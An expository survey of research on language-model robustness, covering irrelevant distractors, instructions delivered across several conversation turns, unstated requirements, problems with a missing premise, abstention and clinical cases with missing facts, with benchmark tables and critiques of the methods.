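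The audited set has only 117 problems. For a model that scores 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the test could easily fail to detect a real fall of 3 or 4 points, though it would detect a fall of 30.

### How far to trust the audit

Claude Opus also audited the remarks, and it was more lenient, keeping 36% of them. The researchers measured the two auditors' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

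$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of remarks on which the auditors agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two auditors' kappa was 0.32, which is weak agreement.

Much of the disagreement may be about strictness. If we count only whether each auditor kept or rejected a remark, chance agreement is

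$$p_e = 0.12 \times 0.36 + 0.88 \times 0.64 \approx 0.61.$$

A kappa of 0.32 then means that the two models agreed on about 73% of the remarks, and that about 100 of the 117 remarks GPT-5.5 kept were also on Claude's list. Claude kept three times as many remarks as GPT-5.5, so kappa could have reached only about 0.4 even if Claude had kept all 117. The fall was also indistinguishable from zero on Claude's longer list, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's strictness.

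A more serious worry is that deciding whether a remark is relevant is nearly the same task as solving the problem. A model that wrongly subtracts the small kiwis will also label the remark about them as relevant, and the audit will remove the problem. This could remove evidence of fragile reasoning from the results without making the test fairer. Using Claude Opus as an auditor is especially risky because it was also one of the models tested.

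The researchers' defence of the models shows how this could happen. They ask why anyone would mention that 4 of the 20 apricots on a tree are unusually small unless those apricots should be left out, but small apricots still count as apricots. One remark that passed the audit says that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls. Both remarks describe some members of a group without changing how many there are, but the one about apricots is more tempting to use. If the audit removed the tempting remarks and kept the others, it removed the cases on which Apple's argument depends.

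Neither group tested people. Giving all 945 problems to adults or older schoolchildren would help settle the dispute. If nearly everyone counted the small fruit, a model that subtracted it would be making a mistake. If people split between two answers, the split would give a rough ceiling on accuracy for that problem.

The similar average drops in accuracy on the full sets also don't show that Apple's remarks were as unclear as Claude's, because Apple's could have been clearer but more tempting.

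### Distractors chosen by hand

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt GSM-NoOp with more human involvement. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three remarks for each template, and a person chose one that left the answer unchanged but was plausible enough to distract. The researchers also wrote two kinds of neutral remark for comparison. One kind repeated the distractor's number in a purely descriptive statement, and the other contained no number. The table shows how many points three open models from 2024 lost with each kind of remark when they reasoned step by step.

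| Model | Neutral, no number | Neutral, same number | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |

Extra text alone barely reduced accuracy. Neutral remarks containing a number caused smaller losses than remarks that seemed relevant, but those losses are better evidence of fragile reasoning because the neutral remarks gave the models little reason to calculate anything. Most of the fall in accuracy, though, depended on what the distractor seemed to mean. Choosing remarks for their power to distract probably favoured ones that were arguably relevant, and the researchers checked only a random subset of the finished problems by hand. Some of the 17 points that Llama lost may therefore come from remarks that people would also have used in their calculations.

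Qu and Gomes then looked for where the error arises in Llama's 80 successive layers. They took problems that the model solved with a neutral remark but failed with a distractor, and copied its internal representation of the neutral version into its processing of the distractor version. Copying at layers up to 22 carried over the neutral version's full effect on the final answer, but by layer 36 copying had almost no effect. Their other experiments suggest that the model selects the operations between these layers and fills in the numbers around layer 40. The distractor therefore seems to corrupt the plan for solving the problem rather than the arithmetic.

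They also identified 134 attention heads, components that carry information between words, that worked against using the distractor. Doubling the output of these heads let Llama solve 51% of the problems it had failed, compared with 19% when the researchers doubled a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere. The model was therefore often able to produce the intended answer. But a model that sensibly took a remark to be relevant would also plan an extra operation, so we can't tell from the location of the change whether it was a mistake.

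*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) avoids the argument about wording by generating problems from graphs that represent the reasoning needed, then inserting distractors at controlled points, so the problem's structure determines whether a quantity is needed rather than a reader's judgement. The tested models were still significantly sensitive to distractors, which affected both the steps they chose and their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors improved accuracy, even on problems unlike those in the training set. This is evidence against Mirzadeh and colleagues' view that further training would not easily fix the weakness.

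## Instructions given in pieces or with requirements left unsaid

Removing, blurring or adding information in a question can mean that its gold answer no longer fits. Researchers can avoid this by spreading all the original information over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split about 600 complete tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal the pieces one at a time. Each task is underspecified at first, but the model has everything it needs by the last message.

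One of their examples comes from GSM8K, the set of school word problems that Apple's researchers also used. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? He loses 8 an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages say that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers just before the last message will probably give 3 hours, which is sensible at that point, and it can correct itself once that message arrives.

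### How the researchers split the tasks

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for other software ("actions"), solving GSM8K problems, writing captions for tables, and summarizing about twenty documents. GPT-4o divided each instruction into units of information and reworded each unit as a message a user might send. The first message had to state the overall goal, and the rest had to make sense in any order.

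To check that the pieces kept all the necessary information, the researchers ran each task ten times in its original form, ten times with the pieces joined into one list, and ten times with the list shuffled. Writing $\bar{P}$ for the average score, they kept a task only if

$$\bar{P}_{\text{joined}} \ge 0.8\,\bar{P}_{\text{original}} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar{P}_{\text{shuffled}} \ge 0.8\,\bar{P}_{\text{original}}.$$

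Two of the researchers then reviewed every task that passed, editing or rejecting it where necessary.

In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It chooses the piece of the task that best fits the model's last reply, such as one that answers a clarifying question, and rewords it lightly. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. The model can give a full answer at any point, so a task in five pieces allows up to five attempts. Only the best answer counts, so a wrong early guess doesn't lower the score by itself.

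### How far the scores fell

The researchers tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, running each task ten times in each setting. The table shows their published scores, out of 100, averaged across the models.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | Pieces over several messages | Relative fall from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 30% |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 | 59% |
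| Actions | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 | 44% |
| Arithmetic | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 | 31% |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 | 32% |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 36% |

Laban and colleagues report an average fall of 39% relative to the original scores. Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task, and the exception was Cohere's Command A, which gained 0.2 points on captions. The average loss per model ranged from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to about 50% for OLMo 2 13B, a small open model. Strong models lost about as much as most weaker ones, with GPT-4.1 down 38% and Gemini 2.5 Pro down 35.5%. Reasoning at length before answering didn't help either, since o3 lost 36% and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A single model's losses could vary widely between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3 on actions but only from 54.8 to 46.2 on captions.

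When the models received all the pieces at once, they kept 95.1% of their original score on average. This control makes the experiment fairer than deleting information, which can make the gold answer impossible to find. The same models could usually find the gold answer from the same pieces, so missing information can't explain most of the fall.

The control joins the pieces as the researchers wrote them, but GPT-4o-mini rewords them in the conversations, so the control doesn't measure the effect of rewording. The researchers inspected a sample of conversations by hand and judged about 98% to be valid, so the rewording probably had little effect on their results.

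A seventh task suggests that long conversations aren't a problem in themselves. When each message added two more German sentences to translate, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini got worse. A new sentence doesn't change the earlier translations, whereas learning that Jay's snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues also asked whether models had become unable to solve the tasks or just less consistent. For the set of scores $S$ from ten runs of one task, they define aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

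$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude is roughly the score in a model's best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. When the instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, aptitude fell from 83 to 71 and unreliability rose from 13 to 50.

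The researchers conclude that the fall comes mostly from lower reliability, but their definitions exaggerate this. On four of the six tasks, each answer is either right or wrong. With ten runs, two successes are enough to put the 90th percentile at 100, and two failures put the 10th percentile at 0. If a model goes from solving a task in all ten runs to solving it in only two, most people would say it had become much worse at the task, but its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

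If a model solves a task in some conversations, it probably had enough information in the others too, so even occasional successes are useful evidence that the task is fair.

Making the models less random didn't solve the problem. With complete instructions, setting GPT-4o's temperature (which controls the randomness of its wording) to zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversations, its unreliability stayed at about 30, probably because a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

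### How early guesses cause later mistakes

Models often gave a full answer before they had enough information. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation's messages and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The researchers think models make assumptions to fill the gaps in an early answer, then keep those assumptions even after the user supplies the real details.

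This comparison alone can't show that waiting leads to better answers. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if the researchers measured progress against each conversation's actual length, every correct first answer would count as late. That would make late answers look better even if waiting didn't help.

The changes in the answers fit the explanation better. On four tasks, the models' answers tended to get longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer. We would expect this if models kept patching their first attempt instead of starting again.

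The strongest evidence comes from a test in which the user ended each failed conversation by saying the earlier answers were wrong, repeating every piece of the instructions and asking for another try. The table gives average scores on four tasks.

| Setting | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces at once, in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
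| Pieces over several messages, then the full list | 66.5 | 76.6 |

When the full list came at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o had all the information in one message and had already had several chances to answer. It still scored 14.3 points lower than when it saw the list in a new conversation. The earlier exchange must have made the task harder, which is good evidence that the model's reasoning is fragile.

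*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the fall to the simulated user instead. A real person would often object to a wrong assumption, but the simulated user usually just moves on to the next piece, so the model's idea of the task drifts further from what the user wants. This may explain part of the fall, since a model could reasonably take silence as agreement, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o still did worse after the user had rejected its earlier answers and restated everything.

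Telling GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its average score only from 59.1 to 60.2. The researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start again with all their requirements in one message.

### Whether newer models still get lost

Laban's team later repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. In late February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that the average fall had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than those averages suggest, because The Decoder describes the 33% as a comparison with giving all the pieces at once, and the original fall measured that way was about 36%.

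In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) found a smaller effect on factual questions. They split up 750 questions that require several facts and tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores fell by 17% when the models relied on memory and by 11.7% when they could use documents retrieved by a search that drew on all the user's messages so far. With documents, unreliability rose by 47%, less than half the increase in the original experiment.

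*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (November 2026) separates the causes further. It reports tests of GPT-5.4-mini on 107 of the split database tasks, chosen without regard to difficulty.

| What GPT-5.4-mini saw | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | 94.4% |
| The pieces joined into one message | 63.6% |
| The conversation without the model's own replies | 69.2% |
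| The whole conversation | 56.1% |

Removing the model's own replies raised its score by 13.1 points, which supports the idea that models rely too much on their earlier answers. But the joined pieces scored 30.8 points below the original instruction, so about four-fifths of the total fall occurred even without a conversation. The control that worked well in 2025 did much worse here. Rewording may partly explain this. For some of the search-based systems Handa and Azad tested, much of the loss came from rewording the question as conversational clues, before any conversation took place.

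GPT-5.4-mini recovered some of the lost score and solved 75.7% when a second model wrote a clean summary of the task from the user's messages alone and used it to rebuild the conversation. In small tests on difficult tasks, letting the second model see the first model's replies while it wrote the summary cut accuracy from 80% to 40% on arithmetic and from 53% to 11% on code, so one model's early mistakes can also mislead another.

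Training may reduce the problem. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on split GSM8K problems to keep a short running summary instead of relying on the full conversation. Accuracy improved on split GSM8K problems and also on harder mathematics. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method in which a model learns from how it responds when given the complete instruction. The paper argues that models already have the necessary ability but fail to use it in conversation.

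The problem persisted in late 2026. *TurnFlow* (2026), a November test of nine recent models on 490 scenarios, found that models could give helpful replies throughout a conversation but still fail to reconcile all the user's requirements at the end.

### Requirements nobody stated

Users often leave some of their requirements unstated. A company that builds a travel assistant may want it to mention visas without saying so in the prompt. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet such requirements anyway. They chose 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A short program or a language model checked each requirement, and the language-model checks agreed with human judgements 95.6% of the time.

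Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers varied which ten to compare how often models met each requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, all from 2024 or early 2025. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%.

Even so, in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their outputs. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather.

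As with the incomplete programming tasks, failing to meet an unstated requirement is weak evidence of bad reasoning. Another user may want a travel plan without a weather warning. The 41.1% therefore mostly measures how well a model's default behavior matches what the researchers considered important.

Those habits can change when a company updates its model, so a prompt that worked well can give worse results without being edited. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to make its text easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

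Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models miss more requirements when given many at once. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. If GPT-4o had an independent 85% chance of meeting each requirement, it would meet all 19 about 5% of the time ($0.85^{19} \approx 0.05$).

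Some losses involved conflicting requirements, such as making a product description easy to skim while following other formatting rules. But GPT-4o also became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples as the prompt grew, even though this requirement had no obvious conflict with the others. Because the prompt stated these requirements clearly, failing to meet them is better evidence of a weakness in the models than failing to meet unstated ones.

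This is compatible with Laban and colleagues' advice to put everything in one message, because their tasks typically had only three to five pieces. For longer lists, Yang and colleagues tried leaving out requirements that the model already met by default. An automatic search for the best subset raised Llama 3.3 70B's average by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. But the shorter prompts rely on the model's default behavior, so developers would need to recheck them after every update.

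## Questions with a necessary fact removed

In the split conversations, the model had every fact by the last message, so it was fair to grade it against the gold answer. Other researchers remove a necessary fact and never supply it. They mostly count abstaining or asking for the fact as correct, which lets them test whether models can tell solvable questions from unsolvable ones.

### What makes a premise necessary

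Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a formal definition. Let $P$ be the premises of a problem (the facts it states), $Q$ the question, and let $\vdash$ mean "logically implies". The answers that the premises support are

$$\mathcal{F}(P,Q) = \{A : P \vdash A \text{ and } A \text{ answers } Q\}.$$

Removing the premise $P_i$ creates a missing-premise problem if

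$$|\mathcal{F}(P,Q)| = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad |\mathcal{F}(P \setminus \{P_i\},Q)| \neq 1.$$

The full problem supports exactly one answer. Without the necessary fact, that answer no longer follows, and removing a premise can't make a new one follow, so the shortened problem has no supported answer.

In one example from GSM8K, James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres, so he runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres a week. Without the sprint length, we know only that he runs nine sprints a week.

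Fan and colleagues took GSM8K problems with two or three numbers, removed one number at random, and had people discard any problem that was still solvable, which left 582. They tested ordinary models and reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. GPT-4o judged whether each response pointed out the missing number and then either declined to answer or asked for it. The table gives the results for seven models from 2024 and early 2025, with average response length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

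| Model | Type | Abstained when a premise was missing | Length, complete problem | Length, premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 46.9% | 212 | 202 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Ordinary | 54.5% | 156 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Ordinary | 44.0% | 246 | 219 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 55.7% | 348 | 838 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 23.7% | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 16.5% | 1,226 | 3,246 |
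| Qwen2.5 32B trained on R1's output | Reasoning | 24.6% | 519 | 2,302 |

None of these models abstained on more than 1.4% of the complete problems, so they weren't declining at random. When a premise was missing, the non-reasoning models wrote slightly less, while the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking. That conclusion fits most of them, but o1 abstained on the incomplete problems more often than any other model in the table.

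Models also abstained more often when the gap was easier to see. When the researchers attached a question to the wrong story, so that a problem about Paco's cookies ended by asking how many pencils "she" has, GPT-4o abstained 96% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 84%. On 58 competition problems with a premise removed, they abstained 15% and 4% of the time. It takes some mathematics to see that a competition problem is incomplete, so these failures could come from weak mathematics as well as from a habit of answering.

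### Picking the question that supplies the fact

Saying that something is missing is easier than saying what. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, gave models problems that lack one fact and asked them to choose, from a list, the question that would supply it. Their simplest example is that Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now? If $x_0$ is the number she started with, $x_1$ the number she ate and $y$ the number left, then

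$$y = x_0 - x_1, \qquad x_1 = 1.$$

The useful question is how many eggs she had at the start. Asking how many she ate would be a mistake, because the problem already gives that number.

To keep out ambiguous problems, Li and colleagues paid people to solve the school problems first and threw out any that the solvers found ambiguous or answered differently from the gold answer.

They tested models between June 2024 and March 2025. These are some of the scores without examples or special prompting.

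| Model | School problems in words | School problems as equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 98.0% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 96.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 96.7% | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% | 94.7% | 30.1% | 7.5% |

In the logic problems, the model gets rules such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn" and must pick the unknown trait that would settle whether Alice has another trait. The planning problems involve stacking blocks whose starting positions are only partly known. The best models got 40% to 50% of the logic and planning problems right, and most did much worse. Part of the gap between these results and those on the school problems comes from the number of options. The school problems had three or four variables on average, while the logic problems had 38 and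 the planning problems 46.

The wrong choices are still errors, because the correct question follows from what the problem states. A simple search program that looked ten steps deep found that question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems. Few of the experiments with vague wording provide evidence this clear.

Li and colleagues also argue that finding the missing fact is a separate skill from solving the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic problems but chose the right question to ask for only 37% of them. Solving one version is a weak test, though, because the completed problems have yes-or-no answers and a model needed to get only one version of each right. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model that almost never chose the right question, still solved at least one version of 1,101 problems.

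Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better support in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, which extended the design to problems with up to four missing facts. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the logic problems correctly once they had all the missing values, so their difficulty was in working out what to ask. The models mistook an incomplete logic problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time, but they tended to underestimate how many facts were missing. When two were missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. No model identified exactly the right set of facts in more than 40% of the logic problems with two missing, or in more than 20% of those with three missing. The equation version of the school problems had become too easy to be informative.

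### Reasoning training and abstention

Users leave necessary facts out of many kinds of question. Someone might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram and forget to mention the dog's weight. This example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some of the questions lack a necessary fact, while others rest on a false assumption, depend on personal opinion, or concern something that nobody knows. To make three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in problems from GSM8K, GPQA and a set of mathematics questions.

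The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly all in one dataset to almost none in MediQ, a collection of patient cases with details withheld. Making the models larger barely helped. Llama 3.1 did about as well with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as with 405 billion.

Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average. The figure comes from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers started from. Abstention got worse even in mathematics and science, where the same training had raised accuracy on answerable questions. Letting one of the reasoning models think for longer also raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Results for o1 were mixed.

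The set-up may have made the decline look larger. The researchers cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and made the model give a final answer. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning models are more likely to reach that limit when a fact is missing. A small model also did the marking, and it agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

But the pattern holds in a wider set of models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families on questions from QuestBench and AbstentionBench. Even though the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were, if anything, better at abstaining.

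Unlike most research on unclear questions, this study also tested people. The researchers analysed answers from 83 participants, who each judged whether six questions could be answered. On the unanswerable questions, participants did better than chance and better than all the reasoning models, and they took about as long as they did on the answerable ones. When people answered an unanswerable question, they often relied on their own situation, such as by naming their own country's prime minister. The models were more likely to invent a typical number and calculate with it.

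The reasoning models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their working and then carried on. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four small models with a reward for stopping sooner. If the working has $n$ sentences and the $k$-th is the first to mention that something is missing, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,c - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notes the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains. If it goes on to sentence 40, it earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns about 0.92.

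They compared this with two simpler rewards, one for correct responses alone and one that also subtracts a penalty for length.

| Reward used in training | Reasoning on unanswerable questions | Reasoning on answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 tokens | 1,055 tokens | – |
| Correct responses only | 1,170 tokens | 1,068 tokens | down 2 points |
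| Correct responses, minus a length penalty | 243 tokens | 275 tokens | down 9 points |
| Correct responses, minus working after the gap is noted | 591 tokens | 689 tokens | down 3 points |

The new reward shortened the reasoning by 44% on average. The paper's summary reports a 14.7% gain in abstention, while its results section gives 17.5 points. But all three rewards improved abstention, including the one that barely shortened the reasoning. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and every reward gave credit for abstaining on them. That credit probably explains much of the improvement, and the extra term mainly shortens the reasoning without the loss of accuracy that a plain length penalty causes.

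If so, reasoning models may abstain badly because their usual training rewards only definite answers. Fan and colleagues found that the habit passes easily from one model to another. After they trained Qwen2.5 7B on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it wrote longer answers to GSM8K problems and abstained less. It also seems possible to train the habit away without making a model worse at hard mathematics. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that, after training on missing-premise questions, the share of hard mathematics problems that a Qwen3 model solved at least once in eight tries went from 86.4% to 86.9%.

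### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that answers an unsolvable question may have failed to detect that a fact was missing, or detected it and answered anyway. Fan and colleagues searched the reasoning models' written steps on the GSM8K problems for signs of doubt. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem could be solved in 95.5% of its responses, on average around the second step, but abstained in only 16.5%.

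Doubt in a model's reasoning is by itself weak evidence that the model noticed a missing fact, because some reasoning models express doubt about almost everything. When Kirichenko and colleagues treated doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, the models were also counted as abstaining on more answerable questions. The problem was worst for s1, whose developers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and check itself.

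In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues gave five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters competition problems that other researchers had made unsolvable. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, and the models did so on 17% to 54% of the problems. In some of the other responses, the models invented the missing information. For example, in a problem about the savings from a television offer, one model added a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the question. In other responses, the models kept returning to the same doubt until they ran out of space.

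The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been going in circles, it could correctly say that it didn't know. When the models were asked to explain why the problem had no answer, they often gave the right reason, although the request revealed that something was wrong.

Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity as they worked through the problems. By the end of the working, its accuracy at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones was usually above 80%. The models therefore contain information about solvability, though the classifier may partly rely on other traces of the rewriting, such as odd wording. Its success also doesn't show that the models use this information. The paper's title describes the models as erring "knowingly", which is a stronger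 claim than these results support.

The practical result is easier to accept. When the classifier flagged a problem as unsolvable, Liu and colleagues prompted the model to consider abstaining. Abstention by Qwen3 14B rose from 54% to 78%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only 1.5 points. If the model had no usable signal that a fact was missing, the prompt should have reduced that accuracy much more.

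In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) looked for the same pattern in factual questions. They tested ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people had listed the possible readings of real Google searches. Stronger models scored 10 to 15 points lower on the ambiguous questions than on the clear ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages helped less when it was unclear what the user meant, raising average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The two groups contain different questions, though, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

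When Su and Cardie asked models whether each question was ambiguous, most correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked for an answer instead, the models answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The contrast is real, but "knowing" overstates what the results show. Most of the models were worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones, so they called many clear questions ambiguous too. A model that calls every question ambiguous would label all the ambiguous ones correctly without understanding any of them. The models also asked few clarifying questions partly because the prompt asked for an answer.

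### Missing facts in medicine

Doctors rarely start with all the facts, so medicine is a natural setting for testing how models handle missing information. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) took 469 patient cases from three collections and sorted the information in each case into six categories. It then hid one category at a time and asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, to name the diagnosis.

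| Hidden information | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 19.8 points |
| Imaging | 16.6 points |
| Symptoms | 7.2 points |
| Physical examination | 7.1 points |

The marker still expected the original diagnosis, so these are fixed-answer rewrites. Nobody checked whether a doctor could still have reached that diagnosis from the remaining information. In some cases, the laboratory result may have been the only fact that distinguished two diseases, so a wrong answer would be weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

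Wong and colleagues mainly wanted to recover the hidden information. Their system, MedClarify, lists possible diagnoses with a probability for each, then generates the question expected to reduce the uncertainty most. For a 50-year-old man with severe lower chest pain, a simpler system generated questions mostly about the heart and lungs and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify generated questions about whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had been drinking, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas. On one of the collections, putting its questions to a simulated patient raised accuracy by 11.5 points when laboratory tests were hidden and by 23.7 points when imaging was hidden. The model was the same with and without the questions, so missing information must have caused a good part of the original errors.

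A missing fact doesn't always leave a medical question open, however. Doctors use a checklist called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A score of 2 or more means high risk. Let $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest scores that the known facts allow, and $\theta$ the threshold, here 2. The known facts settle the answer if

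$$S_{\min} \geq \theta \quad\text{or}\quad S_{\max} < \theta.$$

| What we know about the patient | Facts known | Possible scores | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80, has heart failure | 2 of 5 | 2 to 6 | Yes |
| Has high blood pressure, no heart failure, no diabetes | 3 of 5 | 1 to 4 | Can't tell |

We know more about the second patient, but only the first patient's answer is settled.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 16 checklists like this, asking each model only about checklists it could explain correctly. It started with complete cases and removed facts in stages. The table shows accuracy when the models reasoned step by step and could answer "unable to determine".

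| Model | Complete | Incomplete but settled | Incomplete and not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 81% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Of the 125 errors across all eight models, 102 came from assuming a plausible value for a missing fact. Encouraging the models to admit uncertainty helped with unsettled cases but could hurt with settled ones. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 73% to 86% on unsettled cases but fell from 81% to 62% on settled ones, because it abstained more often overall without getting better at judging when to abstain.

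Removing facts step by step has a flaw, which the same team set out to fix in October 2026. Each step reduces the amount of information in the case and also makes the answer less likely to be settled. A model that only counted the facts, and abstained when there were few, would therefore look as if it understood which facts mattered.

In *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), each item is a pair of incomplete cases with the same number of missing facts. Only one case is settled by the facts given, and the model has to say which. The researchers then add a relevant fact to one case or the other without changing which case is settled. A model that goes by the amount of information will lean towards whichever case received the extra fact. These are the error rates on 120 pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

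| Model | No fact added | Fact added to the settled case | Fact added to the unsettled case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 34.2% | 23.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5, most reasoning | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 42.5% | 35.8% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, most reasoning | 12.5% | 4.2% | 23.3% |

The models leaned towards the case with the extra fact. Length doesn't explain this, because adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length had the opposite effect when they answered without reasoning. Opus 4.5 kept much of this tendency even with the most reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 made only six errors in the worst condition and two in the others, too few to tell whether any of the tendency remained.

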